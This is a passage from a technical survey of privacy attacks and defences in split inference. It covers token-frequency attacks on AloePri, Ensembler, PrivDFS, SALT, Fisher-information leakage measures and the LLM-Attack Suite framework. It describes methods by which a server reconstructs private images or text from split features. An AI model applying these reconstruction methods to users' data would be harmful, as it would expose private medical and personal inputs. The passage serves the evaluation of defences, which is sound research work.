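The matrix Π applies τ to the rows of the first table and the columns of the second, so that the model's input and output tokens are disguised. N_e and N_h are random noise. P and Q are secret matrices that scramble the numbers inside the model, and they cancel because PQ is the identity matrix. The client uses similar pairs of matrices in the layers between and also reorders some parts of those layers. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, benchmark accuracy fell by at most 3.5%. Preparing the model took about eight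 hours, but afterward the model ran almost as fast as before.

The noise and the secret matrices protect the permutation τ from a server that knows the original model. Without them, the server could recover τ by comparing the original and reordered weights. Thomas and colleagues proposed a similar attack on STIP, which Lin and colleagues adapted to AloePri. The adapted attack recovered 4.8% of the tokens with DeepSeek, consistent with the summary's figure of less than 5%, but 25% with Qwen3-14B.

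A server in the strict case couldn't make this comparison, because it doesn't have the original weights, but it could still count tokens. AloePri disguises the text with a substitution cipher that has a very large alphabet. It always replaces a given token with the same one, so each disguised token appears exactly as often as the token it stands for.

Lin and colleagues tried two attacks on this weakness. The first matches disguised tokens to tokens that have similar frequencies in a public corpus. The second replaces each disguised token with its frequency rank and gives the resulting sequence to a neural network that turns it back into text. The attacker trains the network on examples made by enciphering public text.

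The private text was Huatuo26M-Lite, a collection of Chinese medical questions and answers. The first two result columns show how often the correct token was among the 10 or 100 closest candidates found by frequency matching. The last column shows the neural attack's BLEU-4 score, which measures how many short word sequences the recovered text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Public corpus | Top 10 | Top 100 | BLEU-4 |
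|---|---|---|---|
| CCI3, general Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| MedDialog, conversations between patients and doctors | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of Huatuo26M-Lite | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

Knowing the text is medical makes frequency matching three to four times as successful, and having text from the same dataset improves it by another factor of four to seven. All the BLEU-4 scores are still too low to indicate readable text.

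These percentages also need a baseline, which depends on whether they count distinct tokens or every occurrence. Lin and colleagues' definition is unclear on this. If the percentages count distinct tokens, a random list of 100 from a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's would include the right one about 0.08% of the time, so even the general corpus would be 13 times better than chance. If they count every occurrence, a server that always guessed the 100 most common tokens would probably score higher than all three results, because such tokens make up a large part of any text.

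### Why frequency matching needs such similar text

A rough calculation explains the steep decline. In many texts, the r-th most common word has a frequency of about C/r for some constant C, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The hundred closest candidates extend about 50 ranks in each direction, so the public and private frequencies can differ by about 5% at rank 1,000 but only about 0.5% at rank 10,000.

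Two medical corpora can easily differ by more than 5% in how often they mention fever. Two parts of the same dataset differ only by chance, but that difference can also be large for rare tokens. If a token appears k times, the random error in its count is typically about √k, so the server needs about 400 appearances to measure the token's frequency to within 5%. Names and rare diagnoses, which may be the most sensitive words, seldom appear that often.

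*AlienLM* (2026), which describes another defence that replaces tokens one for one, reports even lower recovery. Frequency matching found fewer than 0.01% of its tokens, and other public corpora did similarly poorly. The paper attributes this to only a handful of very common tokens having distinctive frequencies. The figure isn't directly comparable with AloePri's, because finding the exact token is harder than including it in a list of 100.

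Both sets of results come from the designers of the defences, who have less reason than an outsider to look for the strongest attack. Frequency matching also ignores which tokens occur together. A server could describe each disguised token by the tokens that usually appear near it and look for a public token with similar neighbours, similar to how mini-vec2vec matches clusters of embeddings. This should tolerate a change of subject better than matching frequencies alone, because "fever" appears near "temperature" in most medical writing.

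In AloePri's own threat model, the server may not need a medical corpus. It can access the original model, so it could generate large amounts of text from both the original and disguised models, starting each text from random tokens. AloePri barely changes the model's behaviour, so the two sets of text should have nearly the same distribution apart from the disguise. Neither of Lin and colleagues' frequency attacks uses this source of data. A strict server would have only the disguised model's text.

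### Gradual decline and collapse

Of the attacks tested with different public data, feature-space hijacking degrades most gradually. SDAR and FORA also degrade gradually as the number of public images falls, and FORA loses little quality when images from a different source show the same objects. Its results for faces are considerably worse with another source, but still useful to an attacker. Token-frequency matching degrades most, losing about three quarters of its success when the public data comes from another medical corpus instead of the same dataset.

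Image attacks have an advantage because very different photographs share edges, textures and colours, whereas token frequencies depend directly on the subject and the writer. The contrast may therefore reflect these particular methods more than a general difference between images and language, especially since AloePri's client half has no neural layers. Repeating the test with a client half that contains several transformer layers, and with public text at the same three distances, would give stronger evidence about language.

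Unrelated public data remain almost untested. The nearest example is SLADV, Fan and colleagues' attack that makes a model give wrong answers. It worked nearly as well with photographs of house numbers as with photographs of everyday objects. But SLADV only has to find a change that disturbs the model, whereas reconstruction has to reproduce the image accurately. Hijacking and FORA don't need labels, so researchers could run both with unrelated images and compare the results with a guess made without z.

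The image experiments also took place during training. A company hosting a hospital's finished model would face a fixed client half, with X-rays from other hospitals and perhaps no labels. None of the experiments on public data combines these conditions.

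## Defences that rely on a secret client half, and which adversary to test them against

Several of the attacks on images train a substitute client through g, the server half. A defender can exploit this by making g misleading about f, the client half. Other defences ensure that no single server receives everything the client sends, or hide a small extra network on the device. How well these defences work depends on what the server can find out about the client.

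### Ensembler

Liu and Xiong designed Ensembler for a U-shaped split. The server runs N different networks, g₁ to g_N, on the same split features and returns all N outputs. The client runs its last layers on P of these outputs and ignores the rest, and the server doesn't know which P the client uses.

Training has two stages:

1. The developer trains N complete models, each with its own client half fᵢ and its own Gaussian noise added to the split features. The different noise makes the models end up with different weights.
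2. The developer picks P of the server networks, freezes them, and trains a new client half and new last layers to work with that selection.

The loss in the second stage is

$$L = \text{CE} + \lambda \max_{i \in P} \cos\big(f(x),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss. The other term penalises the new client half if its features point in the same direction as those of a client half from the first stage. A server that trains a substitute through g₃ alone should therefore get something like f₃, which is not the client half in use.

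In the main test, a ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The client kept only the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer, and used four of the server's ten networks. The server knew the architecture and had the training images.

| Defence and attack | Change in accuracy | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0.44 | 12.3 dB |
| One network, retrained with noise | +2.2% | 0.39 | 7.5 dB |
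| Ensembler, substitute trained through all ten networks | −2.1% | 0.06 | 6.0 dB |
| Ensembler, substitute trained through one network (best SSIM) | −2.1% | 0.29 | 4.9 dB |

The attack used to test Ensembler was weak even without a defence, so the large drop in SSIM is little evidence of how well Ensembler would protect against a strong one. With only one layer on the device and no defence, the attack barely beat a uniform image in the average colour, which scores a PSNR of about 12 dB on CIFAR-10. FORA reached 25.9 dB at its earliest cut, though in a different network.

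Hiding which server networks the client uses also wouldn't hinder FORA, because FORA never uses g. Liu and Xiong didn't test an attack of this kind.

They argue, semi-formally, that the server would have to try all 2^N − 1 possible selections. With ten networks that is 1,023, or 210 if the server knows that the client uses four. Each trial means training a few convolutional layers, which a cloud company has the computing power to do. The server would still have to recognise the right selection, perhaps by checking which substitute's features look most like the real ones. Using 20 networks would raise the number of selections to about a million, but it would double the server's work on every request.

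### PrivDFS

In *From Split to Share*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) present PrivDFS, which divides the split features among several servers that they assume do not collude. The client runs one convolutional layer, then scrambles the result by blurring neighbouring values together, mixing and reordering the channels (the filtered copies of the image), adding noise and moving patches of the image around. It then sends one share to each of the servers, of which there are normally three, and combines their partial answers.

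PrivDFS doesn't depend on the server being unable to query the client. In its tests, the attacker runs public images through the real client half and uses the outputs to train a diffusion model that turns one share back into a picture. With Tiny ImageNet as the public data, reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary split. On CelebA faces, with FFHQ as the public data, the SSIM was 0.13 instead of 0.84. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.8% to 92.5%, although the paper's summary reports no loss. An ordinary split needed about 70 times as much computation on the device to give similar privacy.

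Most of this protection seems to come from the scrambling. When the client only gave each server a random third of the channels, the SSIM was still 0.89. When it did everything except move the patches, the SSIM was 0.91. An attacker with three of six shares did hardly better than one with a single share out of three, but no test gave the attacker more than half the shares. If all the servers collude, they have everything the client sent. Users may also find it hard to check who controls the servers, since three machines rented from one cloud company belong to a single operator.

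Liu and colleagues add a key to PrivDFS to defend against an attacker who has the client's entire training set. The key, which can differ between users, determines how the client mixes and rearranges its features. An attack model trained for the right key reached 20.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.77. The same model reached 10.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.19 on features made with another key. Scrambling without a secret key therefore gives little protection against this attacker.

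The number of keys is small because one set of server networks has to work with all of them. Accuracy fell from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with sixteen. An attacker who can query the client under each key could train one attack model per key, apply all sixteen and keep the one picture that doesn't look like noise.

### SALT

Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, keep a small secret network on the device, mainly to improve accuracy. Their system, SALT, is for clients who can't change f or g, for instance because a company supplies both in closed form. The client inserts an adapter S after f and sends

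$$z' = z + S(z)$$

plus random noise. Only the adapter learns. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 left accuracy at about 88% with the adapter, while accuracy without it was below 50% at 1.1. The attack's SSIM fell from about 0.5 without noise to below 0.1 at a standard deviation of 0.5.

Okada and Nishio stress that the noise provides the privacy and that SALT only repairs the accuracy, and their results support this. They assume that the attacker cannot see the adapter, but the attack did about equally well with and without the adapter, even when there was no noise, so keeping it secret gave no measurable protection.

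The noise itself may protect less than these scores suggest, because the attacker trained its decoder on noise-free features and then applied it to noisy ones. The noisy features kept a good deal of information, since g still classified 88% of the images correctly. A decoder trained on noisy features from the adapter, or from a substitute for it, would be a fairer test.

SALT also gives the server some influence it lacks in ordinary split inference. The adapter learns from gradients the server returns, so an active server could try to hijack the adapter even though f is frozen.

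| Defence | If the server can query the client | If the client's secrets leak | If parties collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembler | a decoder trained on matched pairs makes the selection irrelevant | the server can run a white-box attack | a client who shares f causes a leak |
| PrivDFS | already assumed in the tests | the server can make any number of pairs | half the servers gain little, and more than half is untested |
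| PrivDFS with keys | exposes users who share the key | exposes users who share the key | one user can expose others with the same key |
| SALT with noise | a decoder can adapt to the noise and the adapter | the server can make any number of pairs | another user's adapter probably helps little, but f is the same |

### Noise and dropout against an attacker who knows f

If a client adds fresh random noise to every request, the noise stays secret even if f leaks. He et al. tested this defence against their white-box attack. To keep LeNet's accuracy on handwritten digits above 95%, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise had to stay below 0.8. At that level, the attack's reconstructions still had an SSIM above 0.4.

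Dropout, which sets a random share of the features to zero, did better. It brought the SSIM below 0.25 while keeping accuracy above 95% on the digits and losing less than 0.8% in accuracy on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the network, which can classify an image from only some of its features. An early cut needed much more dropout than a late one. To hide the digit, the client had to drop 90% of the features after LeNet's first activation layer, but only 20% after the second pooling layer.

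The attacker in these tests knew f but didn't adjust to the dropout. It looked for an image that reproduced every number in z, including the zeros that the client had inserted. A server that knows about dropout could compare only the features that survived:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \sum_{i:\, z_i \neq 0} \big(f_i(x) - z_i\big)^2$$

This also ignores some genuine zeros, but the image no longer has to match the false ones. He et al. report no such test, so their figures may overstate how well dropout works.

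Repeated inputs weaken both defences. If a client sends the same image k times and draws a new mask each time, the server receives any given feature at least once with probability 1 − rᵏ, which is 92% for r = 0.6 and k = 5. Averaging k noisy copies divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k.

### Measuring leakage with Fisher information

Testing individual attacks can't rule out a better one. In *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) use a statistical bound instead. They assume the attacker knows f, which they consider realistic if the server's operator supplied the model or colludes with a client.

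Suppose the client adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to z, and let J be the Jacobian of f, the matrix of how much each feature changes when each input number changes slightly. The Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ². Its average diagonal entry is the diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL:

$$\text{dFIL} = \frac{\text{Tr}(J^{\top}J)}{d\,\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x - x\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{\text{dFIL}}$$

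Here d is the number of input values and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The inequality holds for any unbiased attacker, meaning one whose reconstructions are correct on average over the noise.

For the earlier client half that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, J is the matrix A. With σ = 1, the dFIL is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so an unbiased attacker's error is at least 0.4 per number on average. But a server that knows both inputs come from a standard normal distribution can pull its estimates towards zero. This reduces its error to 1/5 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, an average of 0.35, which is below the bound. Most practical attacks use prior knowledge in this way. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge this and show that dFIL still tracks the quality of the images such an attack reconstructs.

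They also built ReFIL, which adds just enough noise to reach a chosen dFIL. It compresses the features and trains the model to reduce the noise required. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which was 93.1% without protection. In their tests, no image was recognisable once 1/dFIL reached 10.

| Cut | 1/dFIL = 1 | 1/dFIL = 10 | 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 24.3% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
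| After block 4 | 92.0% | 86.9% | 47.7% |
| After block 6 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 84.5% |

Noise added after the first convolution ruined the model at all three levels. A device that can run more layers can have fairly strong protection while losing a few points of accuracy.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, propose a related measure, FSInfo. It estimates how certain the best unbiased attacker can be about the input:

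$$\text{FSInfo} = -\frac{1}{2d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\log(2\pi e) - \log\det F\big]$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, and a higher FSInfo means more leakage. In two networks, FSInfo had a correlation of 0.99 with the attacker's error, better than dFIL and two other measures, but each correlation was calculated from only four cuts. If f completely ignores one input number, det F is zero and FSInfo is minus infinity, even if all the other numbers are exposed.

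FSInfo, like dFIL, measures leakage and is not a defence. Both depend only on f, the inputs and the noise, so a client half gets the same score whether the developer keeps it secret or publishes it. Neither can therefore be used to measure how much protection secrecy adds.

### Should the attacker know the client half?

Cryptographers have a standard answer. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users must be able to change it easily. Applied to split models, the argument goes:

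1. Client halves leak, because they run on devices that other people own or derive from public models.
2. A developer can't easily replace a client half that has leaked.
3. A defence that fails once f is known can therefore fail at any time, and for good.
4. Researchers should test defences against a server that knows f.

The opposing argument starts from the people a defence is supposed to protect:

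1. Some servers really don't have f and can't query it.
2. Defences that hold against a server with f cost too much accuracy, computation or time.
3. Testing everything against such a server therefore rejects defences that would have helped in practice.
4. Researchers should test against the server that the client actually uses.

Client halves clearly leak in phone apps and public models, but a leak is doubtful when a hospital keeps its own f private. Shabbir and colleagues' taxonomy of split-learning attacks supports this doubt. They observe that many prominent studies give the attacker access to the model, or to data that closely match the training set, and that these assumptions often don't fit real deployments. They call for defences suited to their context. However, they don't argue that assuming strong attackers leads researchers to reject useful defences, and they warn that assuming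 an honest-but-curious server underestimates the real risks.

The claim about computation is true for some devices. ReFIL made the model useless when it was split after one convolution, but lowered accuracy by only about a point when it was split after block 4, at the mildest setting. A phone can probably run four blocks of a ResNet-18, but a cheap sensor may not. Testing against a white-box adversary therefore doesn't rule out every defence that a client device can run, but it may leave the weakest devices with none.

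There is a good argument for following Kerckhoffs's principle even in the hospital's case. If f leaked later, every scan in the server's log would be exposed, and a scan may remain sensitive for decades, which is a long time to keep f secret on a hospital's computers. A defence that works against a server that knows f also protects against one that doesn't.

The other side can answer that a defence that fails when the server knows f may still work when the server doesn't know f. The test can even rank two defences in the wrong order for a given user. In the example with two numbers, suppose one client keeps A secret and adds no noise, while another publishes A and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the server's lowest expected error per number, assuming the server has matching, labelled public data.

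| Defence | Server doesn't know A | Server knows A |
|---|---|---|
| Secret A, no noise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Public A, noise | does not apply | 0.13 |

The noise does better in a white-box test. A hospital that could be sure of keeping A secret would be better off without the noise, at least on this measure. If it couldn't be sure, it would have to weigh an error of 0.5 today against an error of zero after a leak.

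The two sides disagree mostly about how long f will stay secret, which varies between deployments, and about whether a developer can recover from a leak. Neither side can therefore settle the disagreement with a general rule.

### Can f serve as a key?

The owner of an ordinary cipher key draws it at random from an enormous set and can easily replace it in seconds if it leaks. An attacker whose guess is wrong in just one bit still can't read the message.

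A trained client half has none of these advantages. Its weights come from the data and the task, and g carries information about them. Replacing it means training a new one that fits g and sending it to every device. The attacker also needs only an approximate copy, as SDAR showed with its substitute clients.

The developer could add a real key to f instead. Let W be the weights of the first layer of g, and let Q be a secret random orthogonal matrix. The client sends Qz, and the server receives WQᵀ in place of W. The model's answers don't change, because

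$$(WQ^{\top})(Qz) = Wz$$

The developer can now change the key without training anything. But the server keeps the old weights, W₁ = WQ₁ᵀ, when it receives the new ones, W₂ = WQ₂ᵀ, and these satisfy

$$W_2 = W_1\,(Q_1 Q_2^{\top})$$

If the columns of W are linearly independent, the server can solve this for Q₁Q₂ᵀ and translate new features back into the old form. A leak of the old key then exposes the new requests too. AloePri adds noise to the weights partly to prevent such comparisons.

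A large set of possible keys isn't enough to make a scheme secure, as the attacks on NeuraCrypt's random encoder and STIP's permutations showed. The client half f can contain a key, but each scheme that relies on one needs its own analysis. Keeping ordinary trained weights secret is closer to delaying an attack than to encrypting the data.

### LLM-Attack Suite

Some of this dispute is about evidence, since papers often leave out what their attacker had. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, describe a framework for testing split language models that records it in eight parts:

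$$\mathcal{E} = (T, V, O, K, B, C, M, G)$$

- T is the target, including the model, the cut and the defence.
- V is the attacker's position and privileges.
- O is what the attacker observes.
- K is what it knows, such as weights.
- B is its budget of public examples and computation.
- C is the text used for the test.
- M is the measure of success.
- G is the set of controls and the rule for deciding the result.

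The framework saves the split features so that different attacks can run on the same data. For secret rotations like Q, it also distinguishes an attacker who starts over whenever the key changes from one who carries information over.

In their main experiment, Politis and Pappas tested how much a leak of f can help an attacker. They cut GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model, after its sixth layer, fine-tuned ten copies, and tried to recover 256 held-out passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker had either the public weights of the first six layers or the client's fine-tuned ones. It ran 32 public passages through its copy of those layers and fitted a linear map from features back to tokens. For each position in a private passage, it listed 32 likely tokens. It then built the text from left to right, keeping the two versions whose features best matched those of the private passage.

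| Attack | Public client layers | Fine-tuned client layers |
|---|---|---|
| Search from the features, tokens recovered | 94.20% | 94.81% |
| Search from the features, whole passages recovered | 13.71% | 20.23% |
| SipIt, tokens recovered | 95.25% | 98.14% |
| BiSR, tokens recovered | 93.21% | 98.25% |

SipIt also recovers one position at a time, and BiSR uses the gradients from training as well as the features. Against the search from the features, keeping the fine-tuned weights secret protected only 0.6% of the tokens. Secrecy protected more tokens against SipIt and BiSR, but an attacker with only a public download still recovered well over 90% in every case.

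These client halves hadn't moved far from the public model, since fine-tuning used only 128 passages, or about 4,100 tokens. If a client half were trained from scratch, the attacker would have no public copy to download. The attacker here has the client's layers, or something close to them, but neither the server's layers nor the labels, so it is more like an eavesdropper on the connection than the server of the strict case. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about fine-tuned public models and little about a server that has g and has never seen anything like f. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

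The choice of measure and text affected the results more than the leak did. Secret mixup, a defence that blends each feature vector with a decoy, kept exact recovery of passages at or below 1.5%, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the names. A simpler attack recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and every token in artificial clinical notes that followed a fixed template.

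LLM-Attack Suite also has a rule against easy passes. A defence passes only if the best attack does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common token, after an allowance for sampling error. The same family of attacks must also have worked on an undefended model. Otherwise the result is "insufficient evidence". In a small sample, the allowance alone can exceed one point and make a useless attack look as if it had worked. Politis and Pappas therefore advise checking the undefended score directly. The same check would have raised doubts about Ensembler's results on CIFAR-10.

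### What an evaluation should state

For a defence that relies on a secret client half, a reader needs at least the following:

- where the weights of f came from, who has a copy, and whether the server's operator could enrol as a user
- whether the server has g, earlier versions of g, labels or any matched pairs
- where the public data came from and how they differ from the private inputs
- whether the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it, and how much computation it had
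- how well the same attack does without the defence, and how well a guess does without z
- which parts of the input the attack recovered, such as names in a text, as well as the average score
- what happens to old and new requests if f or the key leaks, and how long a replacement takes
- which plausible attacks nobody has tried.

The most useful addition would be to run each test twice, once with f secret and once with f known, using the best available attack each time. The difference between the two scores measures how much protection depends on keeping f secret. A hospital could then decide whether to rely on that protection, knowing what a leak would expose. The developer of a phone app should base plans on the score with f known.
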